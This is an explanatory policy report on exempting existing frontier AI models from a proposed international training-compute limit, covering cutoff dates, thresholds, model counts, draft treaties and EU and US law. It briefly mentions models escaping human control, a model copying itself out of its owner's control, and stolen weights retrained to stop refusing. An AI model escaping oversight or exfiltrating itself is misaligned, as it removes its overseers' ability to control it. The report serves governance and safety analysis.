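# Exempting existing frontier AI models from an international training limit

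## Which models would be over the line on the day a treaty takes effect

Under a proposed international limit on AI training, states would agree that nobody may train a model with more than a set amount of computation. Advocates fear that ever larger models could escape human control or help people build weapons, and they regard computation as the training input that governments can most easily count. Developers have already exceeded most of the limits researchers have proposed, so anyone negotiating a limit will have to decide what happens to models that already exist when it takes effect.

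In law, grandfathering means fully or partly exempting whatever existed before a rule. There are four views on grandfathering AI models. Some people would exempt every existing model and ban only new training above the line. Others would let an existing model stay in use only if it passes the treaty's tests by a deadline. A stricter group wants states to freeze, withdraw or delete the models already over the line. Others would give states that are behind in AI a later start date or a quota, so that their developers could train up to an agreed level before the limit applies to them.

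### Computation, weights and use

To train a model, a developer runs enormous amounts of text, images or other data through a program and adjusts the program's internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs improve. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, puts the number of weights in current systems at hundreds of billions to trillions. The weights are stored in a file, and anyone with a copy can run the model. Some developers publish the file, which makes the model "open-weight" and impossible to recall. Others keep it on their own servers and sell access.

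Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to produce a model's weights. It is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP, and written in powers of ten, so 10^24 FLOP is ten times 10^23. A run of 10^23 FLOP costs hundreds of thousands of dollars or more, according to Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* (2026). At the same prices, a run of 10^25 FLOP would cost a hundred times as much.

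*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of proposals made since 2023, gives two reasons why treaty drafters use training compute as a trigger. Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, so the total works as a first filter for models that may be dangerous. The chips are also physical goods from a concentrated supply chain, so governments can detect and measure them. However, the link between compute and capability is only an observed pattern, and better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute each year. Several drafters therefore plan to revise the threshold, at least once a year in one proposal and every couple of months in another.

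Inference means running a finished model, for example to answer a question, and does not change its weights. Post-training changes the weights by training a finished model further, to make it more capable or alter its behaviour. The Chinese developer DeepSeek made its model R1 by post-training an earlier one, V3, and Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) treats the two as a single model. (Epoch AI is a research organisation that keeps the most widely used public database of AI models.) Scholefield and colleagues report that researchers disagree about whether a threshold should count post-training and inference. If an exemption covers only inference, the owner keeps roughly the model that existed on the cutoff date, but if it also covers post-training, the owner can go on improving a model that nobody else may build.

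### The cutoff date

Any exemption needs a cutoff date to separate exempt models from covered ones. It could be the day states announce the limit, the day they sign the treaty, or the day the treaty enters into force, usually after enough governments have ratified it. These dates can be months or years apart.

Suppose that states announce a limit in January, sign it in June and bring it into force the following January. A model trained from the previous December to April is exempt if the cutoff is signature, but covered if it is announcement. A model trained from March to September is exempt only if the cutoff is entry into force. That cutoff gives every developer a year's notice and a reason to start the largest run that can finish in time. An announcement cutoff removes that reason, but it attaches consequences to a date when no state is legally bound, and a developer with a half-finished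 run would have to abandon it or finish a model with no right to exemption.

Runs in progress are also awkward because they cross the line long before they end. At a steady speed, a run that totals 5×10^25 FLOP over 100 days reaches 10^24 on the second day and 10^25 on the twentieth. Developers save copies of the weights as they go, and a copy from day eighty is a working model. If a treaty exempted "existing models" without defining the term, its parties would have to argue over whether such a copy qualifies.

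The same choice will come up again after the treaty takes effect. If a state joins five years later, the treaty could exempt whatever models it has trained by then or hold it to the original date. If the parties lower the line, as drafters expect, some models that were below the old line will be above the new one, and someone will have to decide whether to exempt those too.

### The proposed lines

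Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for enforcing an AI agreement, four of which set a compute limit on training. Scher and colleagues chose the lowest, a ban above 10^24 FLOP with monitoring from 10^22, because they say nobody knows what scale of training would produce dangerous abilities. Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, in *Building the Pause Button*, would ban training above 10^25. Andrea Miotti and colleagues, in *A Narrow Path*, and Anthony Aguirre, in *Keep the Future Human*, would require a licence from 10^25 and ban training above 10^27.

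| Proposal | Ban on training above | Lesser duties |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP (10^23 for post-training) | Monitoring from 10^22 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | None listed |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | Licence from 10^25 |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | Licence from 10^25 |

The lowest and highest proposed bans differ by a factor of a thousand, and individual drafters have changed their own proposals by more than that. In 2023, Miotti and Akash Wasil proposed a threshold of 10^21 FLOP, a millionth of the ban threshold in Miotti's later plan.

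Miotti and Aguirre also cap the speed of the computers, Miotti at 10^19 operations per second and Aguirre at 10^20. A cluster running continuously at Miotti's limit would need more than three years to reach 10^27 operations, so his speed cap would stop most runs well before the cap on total operations did. The speed cap would also make an exempt model valuable even if it were below 10^27. Grok-3, which the American company xAI released in February 2025, took an estimated 4.6×10^26 FLOP, and a newcomer under Miotti's speed cap would need about a year and a half to repeat that training run.

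### Counting the models

The best public counts date from 2025. Epoch AI lists 33 models at or above 10^25 FLOP in a table that ends around the middle of that year, and the breakdown below sorts them by the developer's home country. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) found about 30 models over the same threshold in April 2025, and two over 10^26. Counts at 10^24 are less precise, with estimates published in 2025 ranging from 50 to 100 models. That range is consistent with Epoch AI's counts of 33 models at 10^25 and at least 324 known models at 10^23.

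| Line | Known models over it, 2025 | Countries | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 50 to 100 | At 10^23, the nearest line with a breakdown: over half US, a quarter China | Many, including DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B |
| 10^25 FLOP | 33 | US 26, China 4, France 2, Saudi Arabia 1 | At least 4 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 2 | US 2 | Neither, at release |
| 10^27 FLOP | 0 | None | None |

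Moving the line by a factor of ten changes who would benefit from an exemption. With a ban at 10^24, the exempt models would include many Chinese models that anyone can download. Scher and colleagues put DeepSeek-R1 at about 4×10^24, only just over their own line, and Epoch AI puts Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B at 7.9×10^24. Every state could hold copies of those models, whatever its own developers had built.

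At 10^25 both drop below the line, and the 33 models that remain are mostly American and mostly closed. Four are Chinese, the largest of them GLM-4-Plus at an estimated 3.6×10^25. The open ones include Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B, so a state without a large model of its own could still run one, though not the strongest. At 10^26 only Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4 remain, from the American companies xAI and Anthropic. If China had accepted an exemption at that line in mid-2025, two American firms could have kept models that no Chinese firm was allowed to match. At 10^27 the exemption would have protected nobody, because nobody was known to have trained such a model, although the licensing rules that Miotti and Aguirre attach to 10^25 would have raised the question of exemption again for all 33.

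These counts are uncertain. Epoch AI rates its estimates as high-precision for only nine of the 33 models, and three of those nine are Chinese. American developers published too little about their models, so Epoch mostly had to estimate compute indirectly, usually from test scores. When its researchers tried this method on models whose compute they knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For Qwen-2.5 72B, the method gave 1.5×10^25, about twice the true figure, which would wrongly put the model over a 10^25 line. Epoch cannot rule out that another 22 models are over that line.

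The pair of models above 10^26 has the same weakness. Kumar and Manning also counted two in April 2025, but Epoch's pair includes Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May, so the two lists must differ. Epoch's range for Opus 4 is 5×10^25 to 2×10^26, so the model may not be above 10^26.

No public count of models at 10^25 or above is as complete for 2026 as the 2025 list, and the developers of the leading closed models publish no compute figures. Epoch's database runs into August 2026. The writer Dror Poleg uses it to find that the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated compute of frontier models, but this doesn't give the number of models. Our World in Data's count by country, which draws on Epoch and was last updated on 19 August 2026, starts at 10^23, so it includes many models that even a ban on training above 10^24 would not affect.

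In May 2025 Epoch AI expected about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of about 10 to 80. In its central scenario, the compute of the largest training run grows 4.6-fold a year. If that pace held after Grok-3, the largest run would have passed 10^27 in the second half of 2025, and some existing models would now be above even the highest proposed ban. No developer has confirmed such a model, and the largest run may have grown more slowly than the trend. In any case, the later a treaty takes effect, the more models it would exempt. Kumar and Manning forecast between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028, up from about 30 at the start of their forecast.

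### Where the talks stand in December 2026

The United States and China, which have nearly all of these models, are talking about AI, though not about a limit on training. After Chinese leader Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, both governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a direct channel for reporting incidents. The two texts, printed side by side in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), match closely, except that the White House now calls the technology "super intelligence" at President Donald Trump's wish, while Beijing still calls it AI. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that neither side had explained what kind of incident would justify using the channel.

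Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen. Before the meeting, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had described the dialogue as a way to prevent misunderstandings and share good practice in testing advanced models, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. At the meeting, Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and for keeping AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Trump told the regional summit there that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but VOA, the American state broadcaster, found no such agreement in any written statement from the talks.

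None of the agreements reported from these meetings limits the computation used to train a model. The only recent measure that affects training capacity is a unilateral set of rules restricting remote access to advanced chips, which the US Commerce Department issued on 16 November. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that rented data centres abroad would have supplied nearly a third of China's advanced compute by the end of 2027. If the United States enforces the rules strictly, Chinese developers will train fewer models above any treaty limit before the cutoff date.

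Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Miami in December. *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (The Korea Times, 3 December 2026) quoted Elbridge Colby, the US undersecretary of defense for policy, as saying that Washington was open to potentially bargaining and making "a deal of some kind" with Beijing. He was speaking about relations in general and did not mention AI training.

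## The case for exempting existing models and banning only new training

People who would exempt existing models want a treaty to stop the next generation of AI but leave current models in use. The most complete example is the November 2025 draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which expects superintelligent AI built with current methods to end in catastrophe. The draft has no clause specifically about existing models. They fall outside its limits because Article IV restricts training, and a finished model can be useful without more training.

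### What an owner could still do with an old model

| Use of a model finished before entry into force | Position under the MIRI draft |
|---|---|
| Running it or selling access | Allowed, though any cluster of more than 16 H100-class chips must be in a monitored facility |
| Retraining it with less than 10^22 FLOP | Allowed, with no report |
| Retraining it with 10^22 to 10^23 FLOP | Allowed if American and Chinese inspectors both approve |
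| Retraining it with more than 10^23 FLOP | Prohibited, apart from carve-outs for purposes such as medical technology |
| Using it for banned AI research | Prohibited |
| Running it after its home state has left the agreement | The state must give up its large chip clusters and show that it can no longer deploy models over the line |

The 10^23 FLOP cap applies to old models because Article II defines "post-training" to include any training of an AI "created before this Agreement entered into force". Scher and colleagues do not define "created". If a saved copy from a half-finished run counts, its owner could train it with up to 10^23 more FLOP but would have to abandon the rest of the run.

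The draft's cap on further training is very small for the largest models, at about a fortieth of the compute used for DeepSeek-R1 and less than a four-thousandth of the estimate for Grok-3. Scher and colleagues estimate that V3, the model DeepSeek turned into R1, took roughly 3×10^24 FLOP. The figures are rounded, but the gap between V3 and R1 suggests that the upgrade took several times the compute the cap would allow. Under the draft, DeepSeek could have kept V3 in service but probably could not have turned it into R1.

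The post-training cap, however, would be harder to enforce than the ban on new models. It applies to each run, and the definitions don't specify whether successive runs on one model count together, so an owner could retrain the same model many times with just under 10^22 FLOP and never report it. Small clusters could also break the cap. The largest cluster that the draft leaves unmonitored is 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues calculate that this cluster would need about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24. At that speed it would pass the 10^23 cap in about ten weeks, but a group could not realistically use it to break the ban on new models.

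Inspectors from both the United States and China must approve any training run above 10^22 FLOP in writing, at the training site, including runs that upgrade an exempt model. Either government could therefore block an upgrade by a company from the other country. The owner must also show its code and data to the agreement's technical body, which shares information about declared runs with both governments.

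*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has the same caps but gives this decision to an international agency. The agency would keep declared runs confidential unless it found a violation. If it did not answer or ask for more time within 30 days, the developer could go ahead. An exemption on those terms would be worth more to a developer.

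Owners permitted to run an old model would also need chips they are allowed to use, and they could be left with none. States would have 120 days to bring their larger clusters into declared facilities, and operators would have to switch off any hardware whose use inspectors could not verify.

The draft is much looser on testing. Article XIII lets the technical body test models from declared training, so the body would never test an old model that nobody retrains above 10^22 FLOP. Yet Scher and colleagues themselves point out that someone might discover a new prompting method that makes an old model perform much better.

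### Why the drafters leave old models alone

The most practical reason Scher and colleagues give for exempting existing models is that, in their judgement, nobody can stop people from using the open models above the 10^24 limit. They think governments could still stop large modifications. The argument is good for a limit of 10^24 but weaker for 10^25, where most models are closed and their owners can withdraw them by cutting off access. Exempting closed models needs a different reason. One may be fairness between developers, since a treaty that withdrew only the closed models would penalise the companies that had kept control of their weights.

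Verification is a better reason for the exemption because it also applies to closed models. With current methods, training a model requires much faster connections between chips than running one, so inspectors can detect the training of a new model more easily than dangerous activity by an existing one. To detect dangerous activity, they would have to examine the model's work, which may include users' private data. A treaty that limits only training would avoid these inspections.

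Scher and colleagues also want people to keep the benefits they already have, and they mention existing versions of ChatGPT as a legitimate use of monitored chips. They describe their plan as a balance between political viability and effectiveness. They argue that states would join because only members could own large clusters of chips without risking a hostile response. The exemption makes membership more attractive, because a state would have less use for those chips if the agreement also took away its best models. It would appeal most to states that have such models. They concede that the agreement as a whole would give up the American lead in AI, which suggests they do not see the exemption as a way to preserve it.

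Some of the precedents that Scher and colleagues cite don't support an exemption. To justify a training limit below the size of current models, they cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which made naval powers scrap dozens of large warships, and the START treaty of 1991, which made the United States and the Soviet Union each phase out more than four thousand warheads. Scher and colleagues adopt the treaties' idea of a limit below the existing maximum but not their requirement to get rid of the surplus. They could reply that deleting a model is harder to verify than scrapping a ship, because copies of the file may exist elsewhere.

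The exemption matters more the longer the ban lasts. Finke's *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) examines how states would eventually leave a MIRI-style cap. He recommends a fixed period, after which a new organisation would set the conditions for relaxing the limit, and he envisages raising it in steps. With each step, newcomers could lawfully match more of the exempt models. The MIRI draft has no end date, and its authors think the halt might last for decades.

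Finke also expects models to keep improving under a compute cap, because developers would still find better data and algorithms. That would shrink the exempt models' advantage over new ones. Scher and colleagues would ban much of the research behind such improvements. They think this ban would make the world safer if it worked, but it would also keep the exempt models ahead of new ones for longer.

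### A pause letter and three other plans

The idea of halting only the training of systems beyond the current frontier became widely known in March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from technology, published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, asking all laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. The letter called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not pause, but the laboratories continued training and no moratorium followed. The signatories wanted developers to spend the pause making existing systems safer and more reliable, so they assumed that GPT-4 would stay in use.

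The letter also exempted existing models, but unlike the MIRI draft, it would have let other companies match them, because it set its limit at the level of GPT-4, then the most powerful model. But the signatories gave no measure of "powerful". GPT-4 was the first model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, according to MIRI's *Summary* of its draft, published in 2026. The draft's limit is at least ten times lower, so a company without a model of GPT-4's size could not lawfully train one while the limit stood, though OpenAI could keep running its own.

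Scher and colleagues chose the low limit for safety. They estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling to a third of its previous level each year, so a limit set at today's frontier would soon permit much stronger models. Combining a low limit with an exemption creates inequality between owners of existing models and newcomers, which a drafter can avoid only by raising the limit or restricting the existing models.

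Andrea Miotti chose to restrict existing models in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (2023), a treaty text from the same year as the letter. He used the same threshold as the MIRI draft, 10^24 FLOP. In his summary, states agree not to "develop" systems above it, but Article II obliges them to prohibit "development, deployment, transfer, possession and use" for both civilian and military purposes, and the treaty has no exemption for models that already exist. It would enter into force 60 days after the second state ratified it, and from that day both states would have to forbid their companies to keep any model above the threshold or sell access to it.

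Miotti also planned to lower the threshold as algorithms improved. Each reduction would outlaw models that had been lawful, whereas the MIRI draft would let people keep using finished models after the threshold fell. Between 10^21 and 10^24 FLOP, he would allow use only if the user could show that it followed safety regulations, and here too he did not distinguish between old and new models.

The other two plans are mostly about models that nobody has built yet. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), the "pause button" proposal, aims to prevent dangerous models from being trained and deployed, which it contrasts with oversight after deployment. Most of its tools, such as limits built into chips, would act on future training runs. However, it also lists "model locking" among the hardware controls and mentions restricting deployment,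 and such controls could apply to existing models too. The proposal is therefore compatible with an exemption but would give governments the means to end it.

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes closing the "gates" to autonomous general-purpose AI that is smarter than people, and developing trustworthy tools instead. No known model had reached the level it would ban by 2025, so its treatment of existing models depends on its licensing rule.

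### Lawful investment as a claim to exemption

A developer that used 10^25 FLOP to train a model in 2024 spent tens of millions of dollars on computation when no compute limit existed. Customers then built products on the model. Banning it afterwards would change the rules under which the developer and its customers had acted. This is the usual argument for grandfathering, and philosophers of climate policy have examined it closely because governments often base a country's or company's emission allowance on its past emissions.

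Luc Bovens defended the practice, with qualifications, in *A Lockean Defense of Grandfathering Emission Rights* (2011). In John Locke's theory of property, a person can acquire something from the commons by working on it, provided they leave "enough and as good" for others. Bovens applied this to the atmosphere's capacity to absorb greenhouse gases. Industrial countries began using that capacity when it seemed plentiful, and they invested on the assumption that they could continue. He argued that when it became scarce, their established use deserved some weight in deciding who could emit how much.

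The argument fits AI better than emissions in one respect. Emitting a tonne of carbon dioxide uses up capacity that someone else might need, while training a large model takes nothing away from the next company that wants to train one. Other developers could still exceed 10^24 FLOP after the first ones did, and the treaty would stop them from doing so.

The Lockean argument fits worse in another respect, because the United States restricted sales of its best AI chips to China while American companies were training the models that an exemption would protect. A Chinese negotiator could fairly answer that "enough and as good" was never available. The argument also supports a claim only to what someone has already acquired, so an owner might have a claim to keep running its model but not to keep improving it. Scher and colleagues draw roughly the same line.

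In *What Is Grandfathering?* (2013), Carl Knight concluded that the most plausible version of grandfathering is a moderate one, justified by its consequences. He argued that people used to high emissions lose more welfare when they have to cut them, so past emissions should count for something, alongside basic needs and ability to pay. He was not persuaded that past use alone creates an entitlement.

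If a treaty followed Knight, it would exempt old models to protect the people who depend on them. Hospitals and software firms would need time to move to permitted models, and the exemption could expire once they had, so the developer would gain no permanent right. A state could deal with the developer's losses separately by paying compensation for the withdrawn model. Scher and colleagues suggest the same legal route for consolidating chips, noting that the US government can take private property for public use if it compensates the owner.

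Both philosophers were writing about a harm that grows with each tonne emitted, so a small allowance does little damage. A single AI model might do great damage if it were capable enough, and then the owner's lawful investment and the users' convenience would be weak reasons to leave it running. The fairness argument therefore works only for models that are reasonably safe to use.

### Whether exempt models are already dangerous to run

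Scher and colleagues set the same condition on their own plan. They write that governments must control inference as well as training if someone has trained a system that could cause catastrophic harm through inference. They say the same of an AI that can substantially automate AI development, because it could find more efficient algorithms that make up for limits on hardware. They thought it was not obvious that any model existing in August 2025 could substantially advance the creation of superintelligence just by running. But the draft's exemption would cover any model that exists when the agreement enters into force.

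By the autumn of 2026 the first part of the condition was in serious doubt. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) named GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, the highest level in its safety framework. The framework's 2025 version defines a Critical capability as one that could open an unprecedented route to severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In cybersecurity that includes the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, which Astra would need no further training to do.

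Scher and colleagues don't say how much harm counts as catastrophic, and their main concern, human extinction, is far worse than what OpenAI defines as severe harm. But by any ordinary meaning of "catastrophic", a model at OpenAI's Critical level meets their condition or comes close.

Anthropic's findings were less clear-cut. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, it said Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Each company grades its own models on its own scale, so the two results do not show which model is more dangerous.

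A defender of the exemption can point out that these judgements describe models without their protections. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that OpenAI restricted Astra's full hacking abilities to a small group of testers. But these precautions are the company's own, and the MIRI draft would not require an owner to maintain them or to protect the weights from theft. Someone who obtained the weights could train the model to stop refusing requests. This training takes far less than 10^22 FLOP, so it would not have to be reported.

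The evidence on automating AI development is harder to interpret. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings, so the exact figure may be unreliable. Even so, such a large rise in six months makes it hard to rely on a judgement from August 2025. The draft prohibits members from using AI for banned research, but to enforce this, inspectors would need to know what a running model is working on. Scher and colleagues hoped to avoid such checks, and say it is unclear how difficult the checks would be.

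Another defence of the exemption is that the dangerous models will exist with or without a treaty. A ban on new training that left Astra alone would still prevent its successors. This is a good reason to prefer an imperfect treaty to none, but the rush to finish runs before the cutoff could increase the number of dangerous models in use when the treaty begins.

The drafters' condition therefore supports exempting only some existing models. The case is strong for DeepSeek-R1 and the other models just over the 10^24 line in 2025. Nothing in the developers' findings suggests that running them could cause a catastrophe, and they include the open models that no government could recall. For Astra and any model of similar ability, Scher and colleagues' own reasoning calls for control over how the owner runs the model, and a blanket exemption provides almost none.

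## The case for licensing existing models after the fact

An exemption would be safe for some existing models and dangerous for others, so a treaty could decide model by model. Under after-the-fact licensing, an existing model stays in use at first, but its owner must show by a deadline that the model meets the treaty's rules or lose the right to run it. None of the draft treaties described so far contains such a procedure, although Miotti and Aguirre both want licences for training above 10^25 FLOP.

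Some domestic laws already deal with older models. The European Union has set a deadline for them, while California and New York excuse them from one reporting duty until their developers change them substantially.

### The European deadline

The EU's AI Act has been in force since August 2024, and its rules for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, have applied since 2 August 2025. Article 111(3) gives providers of models that were on the market before that day, usually the companies that developed them, until 2 August 2027 to comply (*Article 111*, artificialintelligenceact.eu, text with amendments).

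The cutoff applies to the day a provider first made the model available in the EU, whether as a download, an online service or part of an app. A model that had finished training but was still unreleased on 2 August 2025 got no extra time. A release date suits a law about products but would work badly in a treaty on training, because a government could train a powerful model for its own use and never release it.

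By the deadline, providers must have technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Providers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for anything trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, must also test those models, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The basic duties cover far more models than most treaty proposals would, since they start at roughly 10^23 FLOP. When the Commission issued its guidance in July 2025, Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above that threshold and possibly another 126, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*.

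Some providers cannot do all of this for an old model. They may no longer know where some of the training data came from, and they cannot change how they collected it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) do not require these providers to retrain an older model, or make it "unlearn" data, if this is impossible for past actions, if information about the training data is missing, or if recovering that information would be a disproportionate burden. Providers must disclose and justify each gap in the copyright policy and the training summary.

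This leeway covers only retraining and records of training data. The guidelines give no similar relief from the duties to test a high-risk model, report incidents and secure the weights. The Commission does promise to take into account that outside evaluators are still developing their methods. The guidelines are also not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

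In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The final text from the Council of the EU (2026) leaves Article 111(3) untouched, so the August 2027 deadline stands. It did change the treatment of other kinds of older AI. The amended Act now contains several different answers to the grandfathering question:

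| What already exists | On the market before | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Must comply by 2 August 2027 |
| Systems that generate text, images, audio or video | 2 August 2026 | Must mark their output as artificial by 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk systems, such as AI used in hiring | The day the high-risk rules apply, now 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Exempt unless the design changes significantly; systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 |
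| Parts of certain large EU databases | 2 August 2027 | Must comply by 31 December 2030 |
| Banned uses of AI | No cutoff | No exemption |

The original Act exempted high-risk systems that reached the market before 2 August 2026. The amended version ties the cutoff to the day the rules begin to apply, and the same amendment postponed that day by 16 months for some systems and by a year for others. Systems released during the delay are therefore also exempt, as long as their design does not change significantly later. A treaty that tied its cutoff to the day its rules began to apply would have the same flaw, since every delay would exempt more models. A fixed calendar date would avoid this.

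No provider has yet had to prove that an older general-purpose model complies. The Commission has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026, but they have until August 2027 to bring older models into compliance. Providers can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. Meta refused, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. Signing is weak evidence about older models, because a company can adopt the code for new releases and wait until the deadline to apply it to old ones, or retire them before then.

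### How much change ends an exemption

Developers keep training their models after release, so any special treatment for old models needs a rule for when an old model becomes a new one. The EU has different rules for this for the original provider and for everyone else.

The European Commission treats a model as the same model from the start of its large pre-training run, the main run that builds its general abilities, through everything the provider does to it afterwards. Under its guidelines, the August 2027 deadline covers older models throughout this lifecycle. *Is the AI Act Any Clearer with Respect to GPAI Models?* (2025), by the law firm Clifford Chance, concludes that a provider can probably keep modifying an older model without losing the extra time, unless it does a new large pre-training run. The draft guidelines were stricter and would have treated a provider's modified version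 of its own model as new if the change used more than a third of the original training compute, according to Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission consultation on draft general purpose AI guidelines*.

The final version applies the one-third test only to other companies that modify a model. A company that exceeds one third becomes the provider of the modified version and has to meet the obligations for it. If it cannot find out or estimate the original model's training compute, it must instead use a third of the relevant legal threshold. For a model with systemic risk, that is about 3.3×10^24 FLOP.

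California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has applied since January 2026 to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, including later fine-tuning. A developer must publish a report before or when it releases "a new frontier model, or a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". A model released before then never needs a report unless its developer substantially modifies it. Regardless of a model's age, developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

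SB 53 does not define "substantially modified". Large developers must explain in their frameworks how they decide when a change is substantial, so each company largely determines when its own exemption ends. That may be tolerable in a law that mainly requires transparency. Under a treaty, a company could keep an old model exempt for years by describing each upgrade as minor, and its government would have little reason to object.

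New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred large developers from deploying models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final version dropped that ban and closely follows California's approach, including the trigger for new or substantially modified models, but it allows only 72 hours to report an incident. Neither law lets the state refuse permission to release a model, so both are better precedents for defining a changed model than for licensing one.

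DeepSeek's upgrade of V3 into R1 shows how differently the rules would work. Scher and colleagues estimate that the upgrade took about 10^24 FLOP, or a third of the compute used for V3. Both models fall far below California's compute threshold, so the table applies only the wording of the American laws.

| Rule | What ends the old model's special treatment | Upgrade from V3 to R1 |
|---|---|---|
| EU, change by the original provider | A new large pre-training run | R1 keeps V3's status |
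| EU, change by another company | A change that uses more than a third of the original compute | Too close to call |
| California and New York | A substantial modification | DeepSeek would judge for itself |
| MIRI draft treaty | Any retraining above 10^23 FLOP is prohibited | Not allowed |

The EU's rule for providers is the most permissive, and a treaty that copied it would let owners of old models improve them almost without limit. The one-third test sets a numerical limit, but it allows the most additional training for the largest models. A third of Grok-3's estimated compute is about 1.5×10^26 FLOP, more than the total training compute of nearly every model on Epoch AI's 2025 list. A fixed cap like MIRI's avoids this problem.

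An owner can also give an old model new tools or let it work longer on each problem without altering its weights, and a measure of training compute would not register either change. A treaty could therefore end a model's exemption after a fixed amount of retraining or a marked rise in its scores on dangerous tasks, whichever comes first. The second condition would require regular testing, which a licensing agency would have to do anyway.

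### An international licence, step by step

The EU lets providers vouch for their own models without a licence, and the Commission can check them later, impose fines or have a model recalled. An international licensing system would instead require a check before granting permission, with a grace period for models already in use. For example, a treaty could ban new training above 10^25 FLOP and give owners of existing models two years to obtain a licence.

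**Declaration.** Within the first two months, each state lists the models its developers hold above the threshold, with the compute used, the date each run ended, the versions in service, and everyone who has a copy of the weights. EU law already requires some of this. A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10^25 FLOP, giving its compute to two significant figures and explaining the estimate. The Commission accepts an error of up to 30 per cent, so a model reported at 8×10^24 could be just over the threshold. To catch every such model, the treaty would have to require declarations from about 7.7×10^24.

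States would also have to declare smaller models made by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. The EU doesn't count the original model's compute toward the distilled model's total, so a distilled copy of a very capable model can stay below the EU's threshold. Inspectors would also need a way to check when each model was trained, because a state could pass off a new model as an old one.

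**Conditions that start at once.** Owners can improve the security of their weights and report incidents before anyone has tested the model. A treaty could require both from the day a model is declared, as a condition of keeping it in use. If the treaty waited for test results, the most dangerous models might be poorly protected for two years. Incident reports would have to cover theft of the weights, which the Commission's guidelines already class as a serious incident, along with a model copying itself out of its owner's control.

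The agency then tests the models, starting with the most capable. At this threshold, it would have had 33 known models and perhaps 22 others to test in mid-2025, or two to three a month over 18 months. If the treaty came at the end of 2028, the agency would have to test six to 17 a month, based on Kumar and Manning's forecast of 103 to 306 models. Many owners would presumably retire an old model rather than pay for a licence, which would shorten the queue.

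The tests would have to cover the two dangers that Scher and colleagues identify in running a model, catastrophic harm and the automation of AI development. Evaluators would have to test each model both with and without its safeguards, because a thief could remove them. The Commission likewise does not let a provider avoid a systemic-risk classification by pointing to its model's safeguards. Testing would have to be done on the owner's premises or through a controlled connection, since few governments would give a rival's inspectors a copy of the weights.

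A harmless model would get a licence for the version tested. A dangerous one might still get a licence with limits on who can use it and for what. OpenAI, for example, already restricts GPT-6 Astra's full hacking abilities to selected testers. A licence would make that restriction an obligation, and the agency could check that the company kept to it. Licences would have to expire after a few years, because people may discover ways to get more capability out of an old model.

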